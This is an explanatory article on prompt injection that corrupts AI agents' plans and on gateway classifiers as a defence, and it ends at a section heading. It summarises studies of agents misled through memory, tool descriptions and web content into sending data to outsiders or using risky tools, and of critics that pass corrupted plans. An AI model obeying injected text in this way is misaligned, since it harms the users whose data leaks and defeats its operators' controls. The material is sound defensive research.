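# Prompt injection that corrupts an AI agent's plan, and classifying prompts at a gateway as a defence

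## How agents plan, and why instructions and data get mixed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and can call tools such as search, email or code execution. Its plan is the sequence of steps it chooses. An agent may write its plan out or leave it implicit in its reasoning before or between tool calls. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not authorise. Plan corruption occurs when such text reaches an agent before the tool calls that matter and changes the plan's goal, the order of its steps, its premises or the role the agent assumes. One common defence is a classifier at a gateway, a service that passes requests and responses between an application and a model. The classifier reads the text of each request and labels or scores it as injection or benign.

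### The agent loop

Suppose an analyst asks her company's assistant to prepare the quarterly finance report from internal documents and email it to her manager. Nobody in this example means any harm. The assistant has three tools, which search the document store, open a file and send email.

Before the model generates anything, the software around it assembles a prompt. This contains the system prompt, where the operator has written standing rules (for example, that reports go only to company addresses), a description of each tool and its arguments, and the analyst's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The prompt becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that index the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens from them. The output is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it is a tool call,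 the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool call.

For the finance report, the model's first pass might produce a plan to find the quarter's ledgers and departmental summaries, add up the figures, draft the report and send it. The model outputs a search request, and the results list a dozen files. On the next pass it opens one of them, which contains a note that a later file restates the travel costs, so it adds a step to the plan and fetches that file. This ordinary replanning is most of what makes an agent more useful than a script, so a sensible defence cannot simply forbid an agent from changing its actions in response to what it reads.

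Mixing reasoning with tool use goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method in which a model alternates between "thoughts" and actions. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but it shapes the next action. Codex also has a dedicated tool for updating its task plan, so its plan can exist as a separate object that software could inspect. In many agents, the plan exists only as part of the generated text.

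Text accumulates as the loop runs, which matters to anyone who wants to screen it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the system prompt, tool definitions, conversation history, tool inputs and tool outputs all build up in one context, which does not reset between passes. A sentence from the third file is therefore still in the context when the model fills in the address line of the email. When the context nears its limit, the software replaces older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The summary could omit a rule the analyst stated at the start but include a sentence from a file, with no sign of where it came from.

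The agent also sends the same text to the model repeatedly. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, each pass makes exactly one call to the model, and each call carries the full history. Codex also begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If a report takes twelve passes, the assistant sends twelve requests, and a file it opened on the first pass appears in eleven of them.

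### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when someone types it into the prompt and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads. The direct form became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, would obey an order inside the passage. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and showed that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page.

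Indirect injection changed who could attack in 2023. An attacker needs access to the prompt for a direct injection, but for an indirect one they only have to put text where an agent will later read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. In the finance example, the text could be in a supplier's invoice in the document store. The attacker never interacts with the assistant, and the victim is an analyst who made a reasonable request.

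The two forms overlap when attackers plant instructions in text that a user then copies and pastes into a chatbot, a case Greshake and colleagues describe. The instructions arrive by the direct route, but the user is the victim. This matters because many defences treat whatever the user types as trustworthy. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that once a user has pasted hostile text, the trust labels are wrong from the start.

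An injection makes a plain chatbot give a bad answer. Dong, Lu and colleagues explain in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) that an injection into an agent can change which tool the model selects, the values it passes to that tool and how it interprets earlier results.

### Why the model has no enforced boundary

The application holds the system prompt, the analyst's request and the supplier's invoice as separate items while it assembles the prompt, but the model receives one sequence of tokens. Role markers in that sequence indicate which text comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. However, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) also found, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, that models infer the source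 of text from how it sounds.

A model can confuse instructions with data because its first operation treats them alike. It converts each token into a vector using one lookup table for the whole sequence, so the word "send" starts out as the same vector in the analyst's request and in an invoice. The model then has to infer from context, using what it learned in training, whether either is an order.

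That inference can go wrong with no attacker present. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, give the example of a simulated email client that was told to summarise messages and never to act on requests inside them. When a message from a colleague planning a team event asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, the model sent one.

The same study offers a way to measure the problem. The experimenters take a small question with a one-word answer that would hardly appear by chance, and place it once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the data, where it should not. The separation score is then

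(questions answered among the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (questions answered among the instructions).

A model that treats both places alike scores zero. Over 9,160 test items, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and the more capable model in a family tended to score lower. Careful prompting raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though it still answered hundreds of questions it should have ignored. Fine-tuning raised the seven open models' average score to 95.5%, but it also reduced the share of questions they answered when they were supposed to, from 67.8% to 50.0%.

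These nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The lowest scores also overstate the problem somewhat, because the experimenters had to use the user's message as a stand-in for "data", and developers train models to do what users ask. The observation that none of the models had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data is less dated.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn that observation into a theorem. Imagine an ideal observer who receives one of the model's internal representations and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

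P = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At a TV of 0.9 the observer is wrong 5% of the time, and only at exactly 1 does the error vanish. From this and two further steps, Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing operating inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that decisions such as authorising a tool call depend only on what untrusted text means. The way someone has encoded it can always matter too.

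The overlap is certain for raw token vectors, since a word like "the" has the same vector wherever it appears. For representations deeper in the network, which take context into account, the proof assumes the overlap. The result rules out a guarantee of zero error, but the error could be tiny, and how often a given model will fail remains open. The result also doesn't apply to three kinds of design: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that structurally blocks untrusted text from influencing control decisions, and policy engines outside the model, which some agent designs rely on to keep planning apart from untrusted data.

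*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a change of architecture helps models separate instructions from data. It applies a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token, so that "send" in an invoice starts out with a different vector from "send" in a request. The paper compares this with ordinary models that had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. The rotation lowered the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their stated aim) from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Some attacks still succeeded, even though data and instructions were distinguishable from the model's first layer. The tests used small open models, single exchanges and no training against attacks, so agents may behave differently.

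### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection exploits the same kind of confusion between instructions and data. Applications query databases in SQL, and a careless application builds a query by pasting a user's input into a command. If the input contains SQL, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command first and supplying the user's input separately, so the database never interprets that input as a command. Willison drew this parallel in the post that named prompt injection, and he hoped for a similar solution in which a model's interface would have one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

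In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, acknowledges that both attacks make data work as an instruction. For example, when a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the candidate may have hidden a line in it telling the system to approve it. But databases treat instructions and data as different kinds of thing, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that difference, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Narisetty and colleagues make the same point, noting that a parser can use SQL's grammar to separate commands from values, but natural language has no grammar suited to this.

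The comparison also fails because an agent sometimes needs to change its plan in response to data. A customer's name never needs to change the structure of a database query, but in the finance example, the note about restated travel costs did need to change the assistant's plan. Even a perfect data slot would not settle which changes of plan a document may properly cause.

David C therefore prefers another old idea from security, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that operators should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and should not use models in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He lists detection among current mitigations, but is wary of filters that block known phrases,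 because an attacker can reword without limit. He is also wary of any product whose makers claim it will "stop" prompt injection.

Narisetty and colleagues write that, for older vulnerabilities, "detection lost and structure won". Parameterised queries ended SQL injection, which better detection of malicious queries had not done. A gateway classifier also relies on detection, so this history counts against it. The argument for using one anyway is that there is not yet a structural fix inside the model, and a filter that catches some attacks reduces the number that reach it.

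### What a gateway classifier decides

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes two families of defence. One strengthens the boundary between instructions and data through the way developers build prompts or train models. The other, which includes gateway classifiers, transforms or filters untrusted content before it reaches the model. An operator can install a gateway classifier without changing the model. In Codex, for instance, the operator can change a setting so that the agent sends its requests to a gateway, which forwards them. The agent includes each tool result it sends back in its next request, so the gateway can examine a file's text before the model uses it to plan. However, the gateway cannot read some of the model's earlier reasoning, which Codex requests carry in encrypted form and only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

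The classifier only determines whether a given text is an injection. It doesn't determine whether the report should go to the manager, or whether the assistant should be sending email at all. Even identifying injections can be difficult. Suppose a departmental summary ends by asking readers to forward any corrections to the audit team. That request is an instruction inside data, but its author meant it for human colleagues. Flagging it would interrupt honest work, but a classifier that has learned to ignore such lines may also miss a hostile one with similar wording.

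Most detectors give each input a score and flag it as an injection if the score is above a threshold that the operator picks. Recall is the share of injections flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs flagged. The invented counts below are for a single detector run on 100 injections and 900 benign inputs, at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Injections flagged | Injections missed | Benign inputs flagged | Benign inputs passed | Recall | False-positive rate |
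|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 45 ÷ 900 = 5% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% | 9 ÷ 900 = 1% |

At the higher threshold, the detector flags 36 fewer benign inputs but misses 20 more injections. The detector is the same in both rows, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Both figures also depend on what counts as one input, which might be a whole request, a single message or a passage from a file. If an agent resends its history on every pass, the classifier can receive the same departmental summary eleven times.

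## Mapping how untrusted text can change a plan

To place a classifier well, a defender first has to know what text reaches the planner, which is the model or model call that produces the plan. In the finance example, the planner has already received a lot of text before the assistant runs its first search.

### What reaches the planner before the first tool call

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists four inputs to a typical planner: the user's query, the conversation so far, the descriptions of the available tools and whatever the agent retrieves from long-term memory. Applications often add their own documents, and where several agents work together, the planner also receives their messages. An outsider could have written part of any of these inputs.

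Pasted text, such as a supplier's email that the analyst copies into her request, is the easiest untrusted text to overlook. Even careful defences leave this gap. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), for instance, treats the user's query as trusted and puts attacks through it out of scope.

The application may also attach documents, such as last quarter's report or the passages in a search index that best match the request, before it calls the model. The model makes no tool call to get them, so a defence that inspects only tool results misses them.

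Memory consists of notes that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in another. Girrens and Wang give an example similar to the finance report. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hostile instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Either the saved account number or the saved instruction can now do harm, even though nobody has opened an untrusted document that day. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes longer delays, in which memory entries steer an agent's tool use days or weeks later, possibly in a different kind of task.

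Xu and colleagues measured how strongly a hostile memory can change an agent's plan. They gave agents a safe and a risky version of each tool and used ordinary conversation to plant a preference for the risky one in memory. Then they cleared the conversation and gave the agents a harmless task. Agents using GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97–100% of trials. In a separate test, hostile memories made the agents run tools in an unsafe order in 53–69% of trials. Both rates were 0% when the memory was empty or held only harmless notes.

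The default system prompt in these tests favoured the attacker because it told agents to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. When the experimenters removed that wording in one of the two agent frameworks, agents still chose the risky tool at least 94% of the time. Summarising each conversation before saving it kept more than a third of the hostile preferences out of memory, but all those that were saved still worked.

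A memory can also mislead an agent without containing a hostile entry. *MemForm* (2026) kept an agent's saved experiences the same and changed only the order in which the agent consolidated them. An agent using a DeepSeek model kept to its reference behaviour on 77.5% of queries with random orders, and on 42.1% with an order designed to mislead. The size of the effect depended on how the agent updated its memory. A classifier that scores entries one at a time may have nothing to flag when only their order is misleading.

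Messages from other agents raise a similar problem. If one agent gathers the ledgers and another writes the report, the writer receives the gatherer's summary, which may repeat a sentence from the supplier's invoice. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that the receiving agent cannot independently verify where such a summary came from. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) says that the agent may also misread how much authority the message carries.

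The planner also reads the name, description and argument list of every available tool. Whoever runs a tool's server writes these, and the model chooses between tools without seeing their code.

### How tool results enter when the agent plans again

Once the assistant starts work, the planner reads tool results too. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness of ReAct-style agents to untrusted content reaching the model just as it is choosing its next action. When the assistant opens the supplier's invoice, for example, the model reads the invoice and chooses the next action in the same call.

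Chow and colleagues compared such agents with Baya, which writes a complete program before it visits a website and never shows the site's content to the model that wrote the program. On a benchmark of injections in web pages, attacks succeeded in 25.5% of runs by an agent that used only a browser, 16.2% of runs by one that could also call the sites' APIs, and none of the runs by Baya.

Fixing the steps in advance cannot work for every task. If a user asks an agent to read an email from her boss and do what it says, the steps have to come from the email. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis that found no tasks of this kind in WebArena, a common benchmark for web agents, but office work may include more of them.

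Untrusted text can also change a plan through failure reports. Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, which plans the work, assigns it to other agents and revises the plan when one of them reports a problem. For example, the agent that opens files might report that a ledger is unavailable and recommend another source, and the orchestrator would take this into account in its new plan.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, tested attacks on this kind of replanning. Magentic-One, an undefended system, blocked 35.0% of attack trials with the model GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.8% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The paper's own system blocked 92.3% and 88.0%. Its agents can report a failure only by picking a reason from a fixed list, so none of their own wording reaches the planner. The system also restricts how the planner may repair a plan and checks each revision against set policies, so the improvement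 doesn't come from the fixed list alone.

### Four things an injection can change

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) divides plan corruption by its target: the goal, the order of steps, the facts the plan assumes or the agent's supposed role. A five-step version of the finance plan can illustrate these targets. The assistant searches for the quarter's ledgers and summaries, opens them, checks the totals against last quarter's report, drafts the new report and emails it to the manager.

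Suppose hostile text in the invoice changes the goal, so that the model treats the task as assembling a file for an outside auditor. The assistant then also searches for contracts and payroll records, opens many more files and attaches them to the email. Auditors often ask for contracts and payroll records, so a reviewer who saw only one of these searches would have little reason to object. The reviewer can see the mistake by comparing the searches with the analyst's request, which didn't mention an auditor.

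The order of tool calls can change while each call stays the same. The assistant emails the draft before checking the totals, perhaps because it has wrongly inferred that the report is overdue. It still opens the same files and writes to the same manager. A rule that lists permitted tools and recipients would allow this, and Xu and colleagues make the same point about lists of approved tools in general.

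The plan also depends on facts, such as which ledger is current. If untrusted text marks the wrong ledger as current, the assistant opens the wrong file and carries the error into the totals and the draft. The tool call looks right because a careful assistant should open the ledger marked as current. The hostile text doesn't need to contain a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrated attacks on three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, using text that imitated data the agents relied on.

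False facts are probably the hardest of the four targets for a classifier that looks for instructions. The genuine note about restated travel costs also led the assistant to open a different file, and a forged note could use the same words. Planning in advance doesn't solve this either. Baya prevents untrusted text from adding operations to a task, but Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that distort the outcome of operations the user wanted.

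If the untrusted text changes the role the agent assumes, the assistant might act as the report's approver when its job is only to prepare it. It could then open restricted files, email department heads for missing figures and release the report without waiting for the manager, all of which an approver might properly do. Forged role markers can help an attacker make this change because they can make the text look like part of the system prompt, where the operator normally sets the agent's role.

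The four targets overlap. A false fact about a deadline can change the order of steps, and a new role usually brings a new goal. Separating them still helps in judging a defence, since a list of approved recipients could stop the email to the auditor but would do nothing about the wrong ledger.

### Why one early change can affect every later step

An injection can also leave the plan alone and alter a single tool call, for example by replacing the manager's address in the final email. The other four steps would still be correct, but the harm could be just as great, because one email is enough to send the whole report to an attacker. The defender could expose this change by comparing the address with the company directory. If the injection changes the goal instead, there may be no single wrong value to find.

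The change persists because the plan stays in the context and later steps use the results of earlier ones. If separate agents carry out the steps, they may be unable to notice the change. In the design Mallick and colleagues describe, each agent receives an instruction for its own subtask and the saved results it needs. An agent told to email a file therefore cannot compare that instruction with the analyst's original request.

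Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, measured how early mistakes persist without an attacker. They gave web agents short notes, presented as past experience, that were plausible but wrong for the task. Five models followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63–72% of cases. For two of the models, they also tracked runs in which a note had changed the agent's course. Among these, only 7–15% of the runs with wrong notes later returned to the course the agent took without the note, compared with 27–42% of the runs with helpful notes.

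The damage was greater on longer tasks. For Qwen3.5-27B, wrong notes lowered the success rate by 2.9 percentage points on tasks with a median of three steps, 20.8 points at seven steps and 21.2 at fifteen. The seven-step figure may be inflated, because the experimenters chose tasks on which memory was known to affect the outcome. They did not choose the fifteen-step tasks this way.

In these runs, the model saw the notes at every step. On the seven-step tasks, a note that Qwen3.5-27B saw only at the first step did significantly less harm. So part of the damage comes from repeated exposure, which also happens in an ordinary agent loop. Removing a hostile passage after the first step may therefore still help, even if the model has already used it to plan.

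### Corrupted plans in two web agents

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether a separate planning layer protects an agent whose stored context an attacker has changed. The tests used two open-source web agents. Browser-use has a controller that picks one step at a time, based on the user's goal and a record of what the agent has done so far. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into ordered subtasks and a second agent that carries them out in a browser. After each step, the planner checks progress against the plan and adjusts the plan if necessary.

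Patlan and colleagues define plan injection as directly modifying the task plan in the planner's context. Browser-use doesn't keep such a plan, so they altered its stored history instead and called this memory injection. In both cases, the attacker could not change the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt.

The first comparison used 45 web tasks in which the attacker tried to make the agent send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. Without defences, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. The experimenters then placed markers around web content to label it as data and added safety instructions to the system prompt. These measures made injections through web pages much less successful on Agent-E, but the most effective plan injections still succeeded 46% of the time on that agent, and the most effective memory injections succeeded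 63% of the time on Browser-use. The markers could not help against a corrupted plan because it did not arrive as web content.

Agent-E's planner gave some protection by comparing injected steps with the user's request and rejecting clear mismatches. In a second benchmark, which tested only Agent-E, injected steps unrelated to the user's task never succeeded in extracting private data, but 53.3% of attempts succeeded when the attacker connected the steps to the task. The planner could not reliably distinguish a relevant step that the user wanted from one that an attacker had added. It also measured progress against the plan, so once a false step was part of the plan, carrying it out would have counted as progress.

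In the second benchmark, the effect of injected steps also depended on the kind of task. Steps on the same topic as the request changed Agent-E's answers to opinion questions in 94.7% of attempts, but its answers to factual questions in only 18.7%. For a finance report, the assistant can check a total against a ledger, but it needs some judgement to decide which records to include.

The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The experimenters also let the attacker edit stored context, so the results show what happens after a breach, not how often one occurs. Patlan and colleagues suggest that attackers could get this access through unprotected files on a user's device, external cloud storage or a compromised browser extension. At a gateway, a corrupted plan would look like the agent's own earlier output, so a classifier that skips such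 output would miss it.

### Tool descriptions that bias a plan

An attacker who cannot edit an agent's storage may still be able to publish a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting an application to tools on many independently run servers. When the application connects, each server supplies its tools' names and descriptions, which go into the model's context before the user asks for anything. According to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the model cannot authenticate these names and descriptions and generally accepts them as given.

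Small differences in this text can change a plan even when nobody is attacking. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models a choice between two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool called this field "recipient_id" and the other called it "to", the models chose the first tool in only 1–10% of trials. When the first tool called the field "receiver" instead, they chose it in 35–51% of trials.

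The preference makes sense, since "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier and the requests gave email addresses. In another test, the request included sending a copy to a second person, and all five models chose the only tool that could do so. Agents need the information in tool descriptions to plan well, so a defender cannot remove it without making their plans worse.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how hostile tool descriptions affect agents. They added one tool with a poisoned description to the tools on 45 real MCP servers, then gave the agent a harmless request. An attack counted as successful if the agent used a different, legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, so the agent never had to run the poisoned tool. In the finance example, the hostile description could belong to a currency converter that the assistant has no reason to use.

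Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks that altered an argument in a tool call the user wanted were the most effective, averaging 46.7%. Extra reasoning did not protect the models in this test. When the experimenters turned on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

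Wang and colleagues also moved injections from a benchmark of hostile tool results into tool descriptions. Almost none of them worked against Qwen3-8B. They suggest that a tool result has more influence because it is the most recent text in the model's context, whereas a description is one of many in a long list. A classifier's good score on hostile tool results is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects hostile descriptions.

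Poisoned tool descriptions seem to have been rare in 2025. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six cases in a large public registry, four of which were proofs of concept. This low count comes from one registry, but it suggests that most tool descriptions a classifier checks will be harmless. An operator whose agent is connected to a poisoned tool is still at risk.

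### A checklist for mapping entry points

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) groups the routes that earlier studies examined into web content, tool descriptions and outputs, and memory or retrieval. A working system usually has others, including pasted text and messages between agents. To find them, a defender can record two complete requests from a real task, one from just before the first tool call and one from after several passes, and go through the text in each with these questions:

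1. Who could have written this passage? If the user pasted or forwarded it, name the original author.
2. Which documents, search results or profile details does the application add before it calls the model, and do the logs show them?
3. Who or what can write to the agent's memory? Does each entry keep a record of its source after the agent has summarised or merged it?
4. Who writes the tool names, descriptions and argument lists? Can they change after the operator has approved the tool? Include tools the agent rarely uses.
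5. Which other agents send messages to the planner or share a history with it, and what outside content have they read?
6. Which tool results, error messages and failure reports go to a model call that can revise the plan?
7. Where does the software keep the plan and history between passes, and who can edit them there?
8. Does the passage go through the gateway in readable form, and does it do so before the model first uses it to plan?
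9. Could the passage change the goal, the order of steps, an assumed fact or the agent's role? For each one it could change, write down the first tool call that would be different.

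## Measuring whether a plan has been corrupted

Testing whether a defence prevents plan corruption requires a way to tell a corrupted plan from an ordinary one. Wang's *PlanFlip*, which divides plan corruption into the four targets above, also proposes ways to measure it and applies them to nine models. The study provides good evidence that a corrupted plan can get past a reviewer, but several of its headline figures are misleading.

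### The PlanFlip experiment

The experiment uses three agents. A planner turns the user's goal into a list of steps, an executor carries them out with simulated tools, and a critic compares the plan and the executor's outputs with the goal. The critic labels the plan "aligned", "drifted" or "unsafe" and scores how far the plan deviates from the goal. All three agents run on the same model, which Wang describes as the usual arrangement.

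The attacker can add one passage to the text the planner reads but cannot change the goal itself. The passage looks like a tool result or a retrieved document and targets the goal, the order of steps, the facts or the agent's role. Wang tried each attack on four tasks (a finance report, medical information, help with code and a travel plan) and also ran the tasks with no attack. There were 3,479 runs in total, about 56 for a typical pairing of model and attack. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

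The study reports four measures:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of runs in which the critic labels the plan drifted or unsafe.
- **Goal deviation:** the critic's average score for how far the plan departs from the goal.
- **Stealth:** the share of attacked runs in which the critic labels the plan aligned.
- **Plan distance** (Wang's "StepShift"): the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the benign plan into the attacked one, divided by the number of steps in the longer plan.

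Only plan distance is independent of the critic. Stealth adds no information, because in attacked runs it is always 1 minus the success rate.

The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over tasks and attacks. For unattacked runs, the distance is presumably between two benign plans.

| Model | Attacked plans the critic flagged | Unattacked plans the critic flagged | Plan distance without an attack | Plan distance under attack |
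|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 18% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| o1 | 37% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Wang also concludes that a critic running on the same model as the planner has the same blind spots, and that explicit reasoning may protect a model.

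### An attack "succeeds" when the critic objects

Most studies count an attack as successful if it achieves the attacker's aim. Wang describes that aim as changing the plan as much as possible while the critic still labels it aligned, but Wang's success rate counts the runs in which the critic objected. GPT-5's rate of 0.68, the highest of the nine, is therefore closer to a detection rate.

A high attack success rate could mean that the planner is easy to mislead, that the critic is strict, or both. GPT-5's critic was strict on some tasks, since it flagged 52% of unattacked travel plans. Plan distance also ranks the models differently, because attacks raised it by about 0.2 for GPT-5 and by more than 0.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, whose attack success rate was zero. The study is therefore weak evidence that capability makes a model more vulnerable.

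A much larger test found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite its high capability.

The definition also explains why the attack success rate in PlanFlip went to 1.00 for every model when Wang removed the critic. The original definition needs a critic's verdict, so without a critic Wang instead counts every injected plan as a success because nothing rejected it. This reverses the meaning of the measure, since success with a critic means that the critic flagged the plan. The lower rates with a critic therefore don't show that it stopped any attacks. The 1.00 is also inconsistent with another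 part of the paper, which gives 0.15 for two of the attacks on DeepSeek-R1 without a critic.

### Does a critic share the planner's blind spots?

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B seemed almost immune according to their own critics, but their plans changed a great deal. To find out whether the changes made the plans worse, Wang had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B judge 200 runs. They scored how well each plan matched the goal, from 0 to 1, without seeing the critic's verdict. Benign plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had labelled aligned averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B. The two judges' scores were closely correlated (r = 0.943).

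This is the study's best evidence, because it shows that the critics passed plans that other reviewers thought were worse, though it doesn't establish why. Wang argues that the injected passage biases both the planner and the critic when they share a model. But the critic, as the paper defines it, receives the goal, the plan and the executor's outputs, so the passage can reach it only indirectly.

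Llama-3.3-70B was also one of the judges, and in that role it marked down plans that it had accepted as a critic. In a separate test, Wang asked models to critique their own plans for alignment with the goal. Llama-3.3-70B flagged 30–100% of its attacked plans, depending on the attack, while GPT-4o flagged at most 10%. At least for Llama-3.3-70B, the critic's instructions may matter more than whether the critic and planner share a model, so an operator could try rewording the instructions before paying for a second model.

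Using a different model may not help much either. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) compared four defences over 338 runs in a follow-up and found that an audit by another company's model was the weakest.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for reasoning

DeepSeek-R1's plans did not change under any attack, and Wang suggests that its explicit reasoning filtered out the injected text. However, o1 also reasons before it answers, and its critic flagged every finance and medical plan when the attack targeted the order of steps.

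Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly by switching it on and off in the same models. Turning reasoning on lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 6% to 51% for Nemotron-Nano-8B and from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

DeepSeek-R1's results are also suspiciously uniform. Its plan distance was 0.00 on all four tasks, with and without an attack, although Wang used a planner setting that allows some randomness. None of the other eight models had zero distance on every benign task. A fault that left every plan empty could produce these zeros, though the paper doesn't mention one.

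By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that agents based on R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek-R1, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the US frontier models it evaluated. Those models included GPT-5, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST used different attacks and tasks from PlanFlip, but PlanFlip's contrast between a resistant DeepSeek-R1 and a vulnerable GPT-5 is still a poor basis for choosing a model.

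### How far apart two plans are

Wang argues that one injection can corrupt every step of a plan at once, and calls this cascade amplification. The paper defines it as the share of positions at which the benign and attacked plans have different steps. It treats this share as equal to plan distance, but the two can differ widely.

Suppose the benign plan is A, B, C, D, and an injection inserts a step X at the start, making it X, A, B, C, D. Every original step moves along by one, so all five positions differ and the share of differing positions is 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0. But a single insertion turns one plan into the other, so the normalised edit distance is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Counting positions makes the whole plan look corrupted, even though all four original steps remain in the same order.

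Edit distance is the better measure here, but it doesn't measure harm either. In the invented examples below, A is opening the ledgers, B is checking the totals, C is drafting the report and D is emailing it to the manager. The last row applies if the software compares steps by their exact wording.

| Change | New plan | Positions that differ | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First send the ledgers to an outsider | X, A, B, C, D | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |
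| Check the totals only after sending the report | A, C, D, B | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Email the report to an outsider instead | A, B, C, Y | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Open the wrong ledger, with the step worded as before | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| Reword every step without changing its meaning | four new wordings | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0 |

The harmless rewording has the largest edit distance, and the wrong ledger has none.

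Plans also vary from run to run. On the medical task, GPT-4o's plan distance was 0.40 with no attack, 0.48 under the attack on the goal and 0.39 under the attack on the role. On the finance task, o1's was 0.54 with no attack and 0.47 under the attack on the order of steps, even though its critic flagged all of those attacked plans. A distance of 0.48 could therefore reflect corruption or ordinary variation.

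### The keyword filter and the two plan checks

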